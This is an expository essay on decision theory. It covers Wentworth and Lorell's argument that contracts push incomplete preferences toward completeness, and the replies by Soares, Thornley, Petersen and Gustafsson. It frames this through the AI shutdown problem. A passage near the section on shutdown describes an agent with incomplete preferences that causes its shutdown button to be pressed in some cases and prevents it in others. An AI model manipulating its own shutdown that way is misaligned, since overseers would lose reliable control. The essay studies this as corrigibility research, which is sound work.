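# "Why Not Subagents?": Wentworth and Lorell's argument that incomplete preferences tend to become complete

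## Incomplete preferences and the committee model

"Why Not Subagents?" is an essay that John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, published on the discussion forum LessWrong in June 2023. It concerns agents with incomplete preferences, which for at least one pair of options neither prefer one to the other nor regard the two as exactly tied. Wentworth and Lorell model such an agent as a committee of subagents, each of which has complete preferences and can veto a trade. They argue that the vetoes make the committee pass up gains its members could share, that a contract among the members would secure those gains, and that such contracts tend to make the committee's preferences complete. The argument matters for the shutdown problem, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes as the problem of designing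 agents that people can safely switch off, that neither block nor force their own shutdown, and that otherwise pursue their objectives well. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to build such agents by giving them incomplete preferences, which would have to stay incomplete. Sami Petersen notes in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that for this to work, the agent plausibly has to be broadly capable and remain willing to shut down over time. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, it is hard to make an agent both capable and reliably willing to shut down.

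### Completeness and preferential gaps

Decision theorists usually start from the relation "at least as good as". An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both. If only one of these holds, the agent has a strict preference, and if both hold, it is indifferent. Completeness rules out the case where neither holds.

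That case is easy to overlook because an agent facing X and Y has to end up with something, and whatever it does can be read as either a preference or a tie. Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), calls the missing case a "preferential gap" and distinguishes it from indifference with a test: a lack of preference is a gap if it survives a small improvement to one option. An agent choosing between two pots, each with ten dollar bills in it, has no strict preference, but it will want the first pot if a dollar is added to it and the second if a dollar is taken out of the first. Any such change, however small, breaks the tie. The agent may also have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg might well leave it just as undecided. Seeing the agent flip a coin between the egg and the album would not show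 whether it was indifferent or had a preferential gap, since an agent can choose arbitrarily in either case.

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, so it cannot represent incomplete preferences. The egg and the album can't get different numbers, because the agent prefers neither to the other. If they got the same number, the egg plus a dollar would get a higher number than the album, because it must get a higher number than the egg. But the agent doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. Expected utility also requires complete preferences. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness.

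Economists have long worked around this by using several functions. In the multi-utility approach that Aryal (2025) reviews in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function in some family gives X at least as high a number as Y. One function might measure the resale value of the egg and the album, and another their sentimental value. If they rank the two items in opposite orders, the agent has no preference between them. According to *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), the functions can represent the possible future tastes of a decision maker who is unsure about them, or the utilities of several agents who together make up the decision maker.

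### The committee in "Why Subagents?"

Wentworth adopted the several-agents reading in *Why Subagents?* (2019), the essay whose view the 2023 piece retracts. The 2019 essay starts from a family of arguments that a system either maximizes some utility function or throws away resources. Wentworth thought these arguments prove less than people take from them, and used an example about pizza to show this.

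An agent prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to one with either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it has. A graph of these preferences has a point for each of the four pizzas, with arrows from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both. The agent prefers B to A exactly when a path of arrows leads from A to B. No path connects pepperoni and mushroom in either direction. On this account, consistency depends on the graph having no cycle, because an agent with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it began.

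One can still number the points so that every arrow leads from a lower number to a higher one, such as cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Wentworth called this a "weak" utility function and knew of no standard term. It is close to what economists call a Richter–Peleg utility, which *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) defines as a function that rises with every strict preference and never falls along a weak one. But swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom works equally well, so picking one numbering treats the agent as if it had a hidden preference between the two, when it is actually disposed to keep what it has.

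A two-member committee can model that disposition. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. Each pizza then has a pair of utilities, one per member: cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and both toppings (1, 1). Both members must consent to a trade, so it goes through only if neither number falls. The committee will trade cheese for any of the other pizzas, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, because the first number would drop from 1 to 0, or mushroom for pepperoni, because the second number would.

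The construction works for any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. If the agent has no preference between A and B, some complete ranking of all the options respects every arrow and puts A above B, and another respects every arrow and puts B above A. The committee has one member for each ranking that respects every arrow. The members agree wherever the agent has a preference and disagree on every pair where it has none, so requiring unanimity reproduces the agent's preferences exactly. Far fewer members are usually enough. The minimum is the order dimension of the graph, which is two for the pizza agent.

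The number of committee members an agent needs depends more on the structure of its preferences than on how many pairs of options it leaves unranked. Two members are enough for an agent that cares about two quantities and will not trade either off against the other, however many pairs it leaves unranked. But if there are five toppings, and the pizza agent prefers one pizza to another only when the first has all the toppings of the second and at least one more, it needs five members. This is true even if the menu lists only the five pizzas with a single topping and the five that leave a single topping off. With infinitely many options, the committee may have to be infinite.

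The status-quo rule is an additional assumption, because a family of utility functions determines which pairs of options the agent ranks but not how it chooses when a pair is unranked. Wentworth assumed that the agent keeps what it has, while Thornley's agents may choose either option. Much of the later disagreement depends on what else an agent could do with an unranked pair.

### Path dependence and markets

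Wentworth's particular reason for the status-quo reading was that it handles preferences that depend on history. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. No single ranking of the cities fits both preferences. The conflict disappears if New York is split into two states, "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia". The traveller cannot move from one of these states to the other, and so never shows a preference between them. Splitting states this way wherever history matters turns the path dependence into incompleteness, which the committee can represent.

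The main example was a financial market. Wentworth regarded markets as the model case of a system that nobody can exploit, but a market in general has no utility function, because its choices depend on a hidden variable, the distribution of wealth among its traders. Suppose Alice always keeps two thirds of her wealth in peppers and one third in mushrooms, Bob does the reverse, and a pepper and a mushroom each cost one unit of wealth. If Alice owns 240 units and Bob owns 60, together they hold 180 peppers and 120 mushrooms. If their fortunes were swapped, they would hold 120 peppers and 180 mushrooms. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so a single maximizer would have bought the same basket both times, unless it was indifferent between the two baskets.

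The economics behind this is solid. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that there is no plausible formal justification for treating a group of maximizers as one maximizer. A group can choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, which a textbook consumer never does. Kirman also lists special assumptions under which a group can be treated as a single agent. One is that each person's spending shares stay constant as income grows, while the relative distribution of income stays fixed. Alice and Bob have tastes that meet the first condition, so the shift in wealth is what prevents them from being treated as one agent, as Wentworth said. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, also require the representative's utility function to belong to the same family as those of the people it represents.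 They prove that when each person has a private allocation, only utilities that are linear in the goods qualify, which rules out the logarithmic utilities often used in economic models.

Wentworth guessed that humans resemble markets in this respect, and that a committee of negotiating subagents would describe human behaviour better than a single utility function. The model did not include uncertainty. In 2019, it was an open conjecture that a similar result holds for committees whose members also have probabilistic beliefs.

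### Two standards of efficiency

The veto rule prevents anyone from pumping resources out of the committee. Each trade the committee accepts leaves every member at least as well off as before, so no chain of accepted trades can end with something the committee likes less than what it started with.

The committee can still miss gains within reach. In a footnote on Wentworth's rule, Thornley considers an agent that holds A, can swap A for B, and only after that swap can trade B for a slightly improved A. Using the earlier example, A is the egg, B is the album, and the improved A is the egg plus a dollar. The veto rule blocks the first swap, so the agent keeps the egg, although making both trades would have gained it a dollar.

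Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its own preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never forgoes a sure gain. Opportunism implies unexploitability, but the 2019 committee is unexploitable without being opportunistic. In his essay, Wentworth wrote "efficient/inexploitable" as though the words were interchangeable, which hid the difference.

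### Soares's objection

In March 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, published a dialogue that criticized the committee model on this point. The dialogue was a stylized version of conversations he had had with Wentworth more than a year earlier. Wentworth told Soares that it did not misrepresent his views in any important way.

In the dialogue, Soares and Wentworth's character agree that being impossible to pump is not enough for a system to have a utility function. Suppose a system refuses to trade one mushroom for one pepper, and also refuses to trade one pepper for two mushrooms. It loses nothing, but accepting both trades would have left it one mushroom ahead. Soares admits that he has sometimes blurred the two standards. They disagree about how often systems meet the stronger standard. Wentworth's character holds that competition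 eliminates systems that lose resources, while no comparable pressure works against path dependence. Soares replies that the forgone gains create that pressure.

Soares first suggests that the market only looks irrational because Wentworth describes its options too coarsely. If the market has preferences over who gets what, rather than over total peppers and mushrooms, the distribution of wealth is no longer hidden. Wentworth answers that the problem comes back at this finer level, and offers two trades. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, so the market refuses both.

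Soares denies that competent traders would leave it there. They would accept both trades, and Alice would then hand Bob a pepper:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | −1 pepper | +2 mushrooms |
| Second trade | +3 peppers | −2 mushrooms |
| Side payment | −1 pepper | +1 pepper |
| Total | +1 pepper | +1 pepper |

Alice and Bob each end up one pepper better off than under the vetoes. The arithmetic is correct, but the deal requires trust or enforcement at every step. Alice takes a loss first. Bob, who has gained two mushrooms, then has to give them back, and he ends up with no gain unless Alice gives him what she owes.

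Wentworth's character also objects that utility scales are arbitrary, so one cannot add Alice's utility to Bob's and tell them to maximize the sum. Soares concedes that the utility functions alone do not determine how to divide the gain, and says that the division also depends on what each party regards as fair. He does not think side payments are essential, however. Suppose Alice and Bob cannot pay each other, but know that the market will face one of two offers with equal probability: Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the other way round. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains $499,999.50 in expectation. If each can instead veto the offer once it arrives, the one who would lose $1 blocks it and neither gains anything.

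Wentworth's character calls this an update but keeps a narrower claim, that the weaker standard better describes the many systems that can't be money-pumped yet still miss available gains. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, won't trade ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and participants in real financial markets coordinate badly even where they could in principle do better. Soares accepts this but doubts that it matters for alignment, where the worry is about much more capable systems. Wentworth thinks it does matter, because finding out what humans value requires a theory of how humans actually work, and they may be more like real markets than like the ideal agent.

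## The argument that contracts complete the preferences

Soares gave an example in which Alice and Bob gain by agreeing beforehand to give up their vetoes. Three months later, Wentworth and Lorell argued that a deal of this sort is available whenever a committee's preferences have gaps of a certain common kind. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous one, so its steps need checking.

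### The pizza committee

The committee always holds one pizza. From time to time it gets a random offer to swap that pizza for another, and it accepts unless one of its two members objects. The members, David and John, have these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both rank sausage first and cheese last, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They disagree about anchovy, which David ranks above mushroom and pepperoni and John ranks below them. The committee therefore swaps mushroom for pepperoni, but it won't swap anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni, or either of those for anchovy.

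As with the egg and the wedding album, no utility function over toppings fits this behaviour, because anchovy would need to have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, yet the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

As in the 2019 model, nobody can pump resources out of this committee, but it can miss gains. Going from mushroom to anchovy and then from anchovy to pepperoni would leave both members better off, but John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract under which John stops vetoing the first swap and David stops vetoing the second.

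John and David would readily sign the contract if both offers were sure to arrive in that order, but the offers are random. The committee might swap mushroom for anchovy and never be offered pepperoni, which would leave John worse off. Or it might start with anchovy and swap it for pepperoni, which would leave David worse off. Whether the contract is worth signing depends on how often each outcome happens.

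### Why the contract is randomized

For example, suppose the committee starts with mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4. It then gets exactly one offer, equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. These probabilities are made up for illustration and are not Wentworth and Lorell's. The table shows the chance of ending with each pizza, and each member's expected utility, under three arrangements.

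| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/4 | 1.33 | 2.58 |
| Both always waive them | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| John always waives, David waives with probability 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1.42 | 2.67 |

David would refuse to sign a contract under which both members always waive their vetoes, because it would leave him worse off. The committee starts with anchovy three times as often as with mushroom, so he would give way three times as often as John.

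The third arrangement corrects for this. John's waiver turns mushroom into anchovy with probability 1/12. David's turns anchovy into pepperoni with probability 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/3, which is also 1/12. The chance of ending with anchovy therefore stays at 3/4, as it was under the vetoes. The net effect is to move a probability of 1/12 from mushroom to pepperoni. Both members value pepperoni one unit above mushroom, so each gains 1/12 of a unit in expectation.

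With these utilities, David could waive with any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 and both would benefit. Most of those contracts require knowing how strongly each member feels about each topping, but the contract at 1/3 requires only that both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Nobody has to compare John's gain with David's, so this contract avoids the objection about arbitrary utility scales in Soares's dialogue.

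### From one contract to a utility function

The general argument starts from what Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness, where the system prefers B to A but some third option C is unranked against both. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album fit the same pattern. Any preferential gap in Thornley's sense therefore involves strong incompleteness, so the argument applies to the kind of preference he wants to build into AI systems.

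Given strong incompleteness, the members look for two probabilities: one for allowing a trade from A to C, and one for allowing a trade from C to B. Compared with before, the committee ends with C more often if they waive the veto only on the first trade, and less often if they waive it only on the second. As they move gradually from the first arrangement to the second, the change in C's probability goes continuously from positive to negative. By the intermediate value theorem, it is zero at some point in between, where both trade probabilities are above zero. At that point, B gains the probability that A loses. Since no member ranks B below A and at least one ranks it higher, the contract makes at least one member better off and none worse off.

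This step is sound when A, B and C are the only outcomes affected and both swaps have some chance of coming up. But the gain from the contract can't exceed the chance that the committee would have ended with A under the vetoes, and that chance may be tiny. Suppose the pizza committee gets many offers and only the last pizza counts. If it starts with mushroom, it will eventually be offered pepperoni and accept, even without a contract. After ten offers, the chance that it still holds mushroom is about 0.4%, so a contract that keeps the chance of anchovy fixed can't shift more than that from mushroom to pepperoni. The committee therefore has a strong reason to contract only when direct trades from A to B are rare.

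The next step concerns preferences that are incomplete but not strongly incomplete. If A and B are both unranked against C, then they must also be unranked against each other. Otherwise the system would prefer one of them to the other while ranking neither against C, which is strong incompleteness. The options therefore fall into tiers. The system has no preference between options in the same tier, and it prefers every option in a higher tier to every option in a lower one. Assigning higher numbers to higher tiers gives a utility function. A system that refuses trades within a tier behaves just like a utility maximizer that is indifferent between those options and does not trade when indifferent.

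This step is valid for a finite menu, provided the preferences are transitive, meaning that a system that prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. In his later summary of the argument in *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth notes that all of it assumes transitivity, but he does not explore the alternative.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences equivalent to a utility function are stable under contracts. If strong incompleteness remains, the members can still sign a contract, and if none remains, the tiers define a utility function. This shows that stable preferences must be tiered, but not that every tiered ranking is stable. Suppose David values three toppings at 0, 9 and 10, and John values them at 10, 9 and 0. They disagree about every pair, so all three toppings are in one tier. But an even chance of the first or third topping is worth 5 to each of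 them, while the second is worth 9. If the committee expects to hold the first and third equally often, both members gain from a contract to trade either one for the second.

That example helps Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion more than it hurts it, because it shows that contracting continues after the ranking of toppings has become tiered. By a standard result, if the members agree on the probabilities and can choose any randomized policy, a policy that leaves them no shared gain maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. In the illustration with one offer, the contract at one third already maximizes such a sum. With David's utility counted twice and John's once, cheese gets 0, mushroom 4, pepperoni 7, anchovy 7 and sausage 12. A single agent with those utilities would always swap mushroom for pepperoni or anchovy, would never swap either of them back, and could choose between pepperoni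 and anchovy with any probabilities. The committee under contract behaves the same way, with David's one-in-three chance of waiving serving to break the tie.

### What could stop the members from signing

Wentworth and Lorell list several ways the argument could fail. One is that a swap may affect later trades. Suppose somebody offers sausage only to holders of mushroom pizza. If John allows a trade of mushroom for anchovy, the committee loses its chance at sausage, which both members like best. Holding anchovy's share fixed then no longer guarantees a gain, because the intermediate value theorem can be used to fix only one probability, and here two change.

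Another question is what the utilities measure. They could be terminal, measuring how much a member enjoys eating each pizza, or instrumental, measuring how useful each pizza is to hold given the swaps that may follow. A contract changes the instrumental utilities. Once David has promised to sometimes allow a trade of anchovy for pepperoni, anchovy is worth more to John than before. So instrumental utilities can't be a fixed starting point for working out which contract the members would sign.

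The members are also myopic when they vote on a swap but look ahead when they write a contract. If they looked ahead while voting, John might vote to swap mushroom for anchovy even without a contract, whenever he expected a later swap to pepperoni. Thornley's and Petersen's criticism starts from this part of the set-up.

Differing beliefs can prevent a contract. In the illustration, John believes that the committee starts with mushroom one time in four. If David puts that chance below 1/13, no contract over these swaps looks good to both. David would expect to give up anchovy too often, and gain it too rarely, to accept any rate of waiving high enough to compensate John. Even when the members share beliefs and there are gains to divide, bargaining can break down. David would like to waive barely more than one time in six, and John would like him to waive almost two times in three. The argument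 shows that some deal is better than keeping the vetoes, but not which deal the members will choose or that they will reach one. The problem comes up again in the later *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, where Wentworth and Lorell give each subagent a veto. They note that the vetoes leave open how to allocate bargaining power, and so how far the system pursues each subagent's goals.

It is unclear whether the argument covers an agent that isn't made of subagents, since a contract needs parties. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth said he expected that if subagents would trade with each other in a way that imitates more complete preferences, an agent without subagents but with the same incomplete preferences would precommit to act the same way, though he had never worked through the math. This is plausible for the contract at one third, which is an improvement by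 the committee's own incomplete preferences because it only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni. It is less plausible for contracts that depend on how strongly David and John feel, because an agent without subagents may have no such strengths of feeling.

Commenters on the essay objected that some changes, such as death, are irreversible. The contract depends on a route from A through C to B, and if C is death, no trade leads out of it. The reply was that the trade from C to B then has probability zero, which is correct within the model. Waiving a veto on a swap that can't happen does nothing, so the members have no way to compensate whoever gave way on the first swap. They have no reason to sign, and they lose nothing by keeping their vetoes. But then the argument gives no reason to expect preference gaps of this kind to close, and a system could keep them indefinitely.

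### Markets, shutdown and a dollar for switching

Wentworth and Lorell draw two implications, one of which is about markets, Wentworth's main example in 2019. They now say that either a market behaves like a single representative agent, or somebody can make money by arranging the contracts it lacks. If Alice and Bob insured each other against changes in their fortunes, the division of wealth between them would stay fixed, and their market would meet the condition on Kirman's list that it had failed. The resulting agent would still depend on how rich each of them was when they signed. Arranging a contract is also profitable only if the gain exceeds the cost of writing and enforcing it, so a market could lack a representative agent for a long time without anyone passing up a profit.

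The other implication is a warning for proposals that rely on incomplete preferences to make an AI system accept shutdown. In *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, A1 and A2 are outcomes in which nobody presses the shutdown button, B is an outcome in which somebody does, and the agent prefers A2 to A1 but ranks neither against B. This is strong incompleteness again. A commenter there gave the example of an agent that faces a 10% chance of A2, 40% of A1 and 50% of B, and could move to 40% of A2, 10% of A1 and 50% of B. The chance of shutdown stays at 50%, but the agent causes the button to be pressed in some cases and prevents it in others.

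Another LessWrong essay from the same month, drafted before its authors saw Wentworth's, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler example. An agent has two members, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. It starts with A or B with equal probability, and is then offered the other plus a dollar. If both members use their vetoes, the agent ends with A or B with equal probability. If both waive them, the odds are the same, but the agent always has an extra dollar. Once the members know which one the agent started with, one of them would veto the swap, so they have to agree before they find out.

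The essay points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each member does best by keeping its own veto while the other waives its veto, so without trust or enforcement both keep their vetoes and the dollar is lost. The essay infers that agents whose parts resemble or trust one another will end up more coherent. It also describes an opposite pressure. Every new preference may complete a cycle that someone can exploit for money, so an agent that can't check all its preferences against each other has a reason to leave some of them unformed. Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't include this pressure, because their members work out the whole contract at once.

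One commenter on that essay doubted that taking the dollar is always an improvement. Suppose a man would, in advance, be equally happy with either of two possible sets of children. Once he has one set, someone offers to rewind time and give him the other set plus half a cent. He refuses, and few people would call that a missed gain. The swap is available, so its probability isn't zero. The refusal is sensible because losing children who exist is a different outcome from never having had them. If the description of the options includes that history, as it did with the traveller's two versions of New York, he prefers to keep the children he has, and the case doesn't count against the argument.

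Another commenter argued that an agent may leave A and B unranked because it lacks information or computing power, in which case it need not behave like a committee whose two members block each other. Such an agent could accept B plus a dollar when it holds A, accept A plus a dollar when it holds B, and collect the money without a contract.

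## Thornley's and Petersen's replies: planning ahead without complete preferences

David and John need a contract because they vote on one swap at a time. Thornley and Petersen argue that an agent that looks ahead avoids the loss without a contract, and so has no reason to complete its preferences.

### Souring and sweetening

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves someone badly, even though each choice seems well suited to that person's concerns. Preferential gaps lead to two simple problems of this kind. In both, an agent holds the egg and can swap it for the album.

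In the single-souring money pump, the agent can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It ranks neither above the other, so if it picks arbitrarily at each step, it may make both swaps and end up with the egg but a dollar poorer, when it could have kept the egg without losing the dollar. The single-sweetening money pump is the case from Thornley's footnote. There, the second swap is for the egg plus a dollar, and the mistake is to keep the original egg.

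The pizza committee faces the sweetening pump. Mushroom corresponds to the egg, anchovy to the album, and pepperoni to the egg plus a dollar. The veto rule protects the committee from the souring pump but not the sweetening pump.

Neither pump forces the agent to take a loss. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls a pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. An agent with cyclic preferences can face such a pump, since it prefers each trade to keeping what it has. In the souring pump, the agent could just as rationally stop once it has the album, and then the would-be exploiter has only traded an album for an egg.

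### Thornley's policy

Thornley, writing as EJT, discussed the souring pump in February 2023, four months before Wentworth and Lorell's essay, as part of a wider criticism of coherence arguments. Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems usually cited and found none that shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar results by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey identify the preferences that fit expected utility, but do not concern dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete preferences.

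One commenter objected that every theorem has assumptions, and that a summary in English may reasonably leave some out. But both sides agreed that if an agent has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Completeness is an assumption here, so it needs separate support, and the souring pump is an attempt to provide it.

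Thornley answers the money pump with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and has given up the egg for the album will refuse the egg minus a dollar. It keeps the album, which it doesn't regard as worse than the egg.

Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against a preference only if it prefers Y to Z but the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this would not have turned X down.

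The result also holds for longer series of offers. At the start, the agent can pick a reachable outcome to which it prefers no other reachable outcome, and aim for that. Any outcome it could switch to later was already reachable at the start, so it never prefers to switch. If the agent doesn't know which offers are coming, it may still end up with a dominated outcome, but Thornley attributes this to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

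### Gustafsson's four offers

Under this policy, the agent's choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar depends on its having once been able to keep the egg. Gustafsson argues that this past option should not matter. By a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. The agent can no longer keep the egg without losing a dollar, so letting that past option affect the choice is like honouring a sunk cost.

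So either choice at the second step is acceptable. But making both swaps is irrational, and Gustafsson holds that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence of choices must include at least one irrational choice, so the irrational choice must be the first swap. He adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent will actually do later, so giving up the egg is irrational even if the agent then keeps the album.

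The precaution works against the souring pump, but Gustafsson builds another pump that exploits the precaution. In the egg and album version, the agent holds the egg and gets up to four offers. The series ends if it accepts any of them, and if it refuses all four, it keeps the egg at no cost.

1. Pay one dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album minus a dollar.

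Suppose the agent doesn't rank the egg against the album, even if one of them comes with a loss of a dollar or two. At offer 4, the agent might keep the egg or take the album minus a dollar. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks getting the album minus a dollar when it could have had the album, so an agent following the precaution accepts offer 3. Refusing offer 2 then leads to the album, which the agent doesn't rank against the egg minus two dollars, so it might accept offer 2. Because refusing offer 1 risks paying two dollars instead of one, the agent accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for an egg it could have kept for free.

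Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. An agent that has turned down the album won't accept the album minus a dollar, so it can safely refuse all four offers. Gustafsson grants that his argument would fail if rationality required agents to keep to a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it. He rejects that requirement because he sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan that one doesn't prefer to follow. The agent didn't plan to take the album minus a dollar because it could have had the album, and that reason no longer applies once it can't get the album.

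He may be right about what rationality requires, but it doesn't follow that AI systems will have complete preferences. Even if it is rational to abandon a plan, an agent may still keep to it. Doing so goes against none of its preferences and saves it a dollar, so any pressure to avoid losses would favour agents that keep to their plans. Anyone forecasting how training will shape an AI system also needs to consider how often such pumps occur. Gustafsson can leave this out, because he holds that whether someone is rational can't depend on the luck of which situations they meet.

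EJT points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms of expected utility (transitivity, independence and continuity) all assume complete preferences. If the argument for completeness fails, those arguments fail too.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley's February policy depends only on the agent's past choices. Read literally, it doesn't cover the sweetening pump, because an agent that keeps the egg at the first step has not previously turned down the egg plus a dollar. In the comments on "Why Not Subagents?", Thornley proposed a broader rule, the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, the agent compares whole sequences of trades, rules out any sequence if another available one leads to something it prefers, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

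In the sweetening pump, this rules out keeping the egg, so the agent swaps it for the album and may then keep the album or trade it for the egg plus a dollar. Likewise, an agent that holds mushroom pizza and foresees both offers will accept anchovy and end up with either anchovy or pepperoni.

John would dislike ending up with anchovy, since he ranks it below mushroom, but exchanging mushroom for anchovy is not a loss by the agent's own incomplete preferences. When its members disagree, the committee keeps what it has, whereas an agent following the Caprice Rule may choose either option. If John is a real part of the system and can block trades, though, the agent can't follow the rule without his consent. Wentworth and Lorell's contract is one way to get it.

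Thornley then argued that an agent has no reason to complete its preferences, whether or not it foresees the trades. If it foresees them, it can secure the gain by following the Caprice Rule and needs no contract. If it doesn't, it doesn't know that its preferences are making it lose anything, so it has no reason to change them. This dilemma doesn't settle the case of an agent that knows only the odds of various offers, as David and John do, but Petersen's theorems cover uncertainty.

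A far-sighted designer or training process could also shape a myopic agent in advance, so that it handles trades it can't foresee. Thornley replied that this may achieve little if opposite pumps are about equally likely. Suppose the agent holds the egg and is first offered the album. In half of cases, accepting leads to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, so refusing is the mistake. In the other half, refusing leads to an offer of the album plus a dollar, so accepting is the mistake. If the designer makes the agent accept the album with probability p, the chance of a dominated outcome is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If refusing is the mistake in 60% of cases instead, the best commitment is to always accept, which still leaves a 0.4 chance of a dominated outcome.

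This reply is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. If refusing is the mistake in 90% of cases, always accepting lowers the chance of a mistake to 0.1, so the benefit depends on how unequal the odds are. The calculation also leaves out what the designer could do about the second swap. When the odds are equal, an agent that accepts each offer with probability one half ends up with the extra dollar a quarter of the time. If the designer makes it accept any swap that adds a dollar, it gets the dollar half the time and still ends up with the egg as often as with the album. But its gap between the egg and the album no longer persists when a dollar is added to one of them, and Wentworth and Lorell predict that such gaps will close. So a designer can have a reason to complete a myopic agent's preferences. A designer who wants the gap for the sake of safe shutdown, as Thornley does, has a reason not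 to, but a training process that simply rewards dollars would include nothing to protect the gap.

### Petersen's choice rule

In August 2023, Petersen turned the planning reply into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He traced the committee's missed gains to its myopia and its status-quo rule, neither of which follows from incomplete preferences.

He starts with a rule from Bradley (2015) called strong maximality. Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. They need only satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. An agent following strong maximality eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then every option that is exactly tied with an eliminated one. If its preferences are transitive, the second step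 eliminates no further options.

Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies this to plans. At each point, the agent may pick any plan that is acceptable by strong maximality and that no other plan strictly dominated earlier. Suppose the agent in the souring pump has swapped the egg for the album. Keeping the album and swapping again are both acceptable at that point, but swapping twice was worse than keeping the egg, so DSM excludes the second swap. In the sweetening pump, DSM excludes keeping the egg and permits either the album or the egg plus a dollar. DSM only narrows the choice among plans that are already acceptable, so the agent never has to choose against a preference.

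The table shows where an agent can end up under each approach. An asterisk marks a dominated outcome.

| | Souring pump | Sweetening pump | Four offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing arbitrarily, one step at a time | Egg, album, egg − $1* | Egg*, album, egg + $1 | Egg, album, album − $1* |
| Veto rule | Egg | Egg* | Egg |
| Gustafsson's precaution, working backwards | Egg | Album, egg + $1 | Egg − $1* |
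| Caprice Rule or DSM | Egg, album | Album, egg + $1 | Egg, album |

### What Petersen proves

Unexploitability, the weaker of Petersen's two standards, is easy to meet. Under certainty, even a myopic agent using strong maximality is immune to forcing pumps if its preferences are Suzumura consistent. Opportunism also forbids passing up a sure gain, which requires planning. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should plan, so Petersen considers three approaches.

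A naive chooser picks a plan that looks best now, takes the first step, and then reconsiders. Petersen proves that under certainty, a naive chooser using DSM can reach all the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, and no others. Any plan it accepts now stays acceptable as it proceeds, and it never later accepts a plan it would have rejected earlier. This consistency also holds under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

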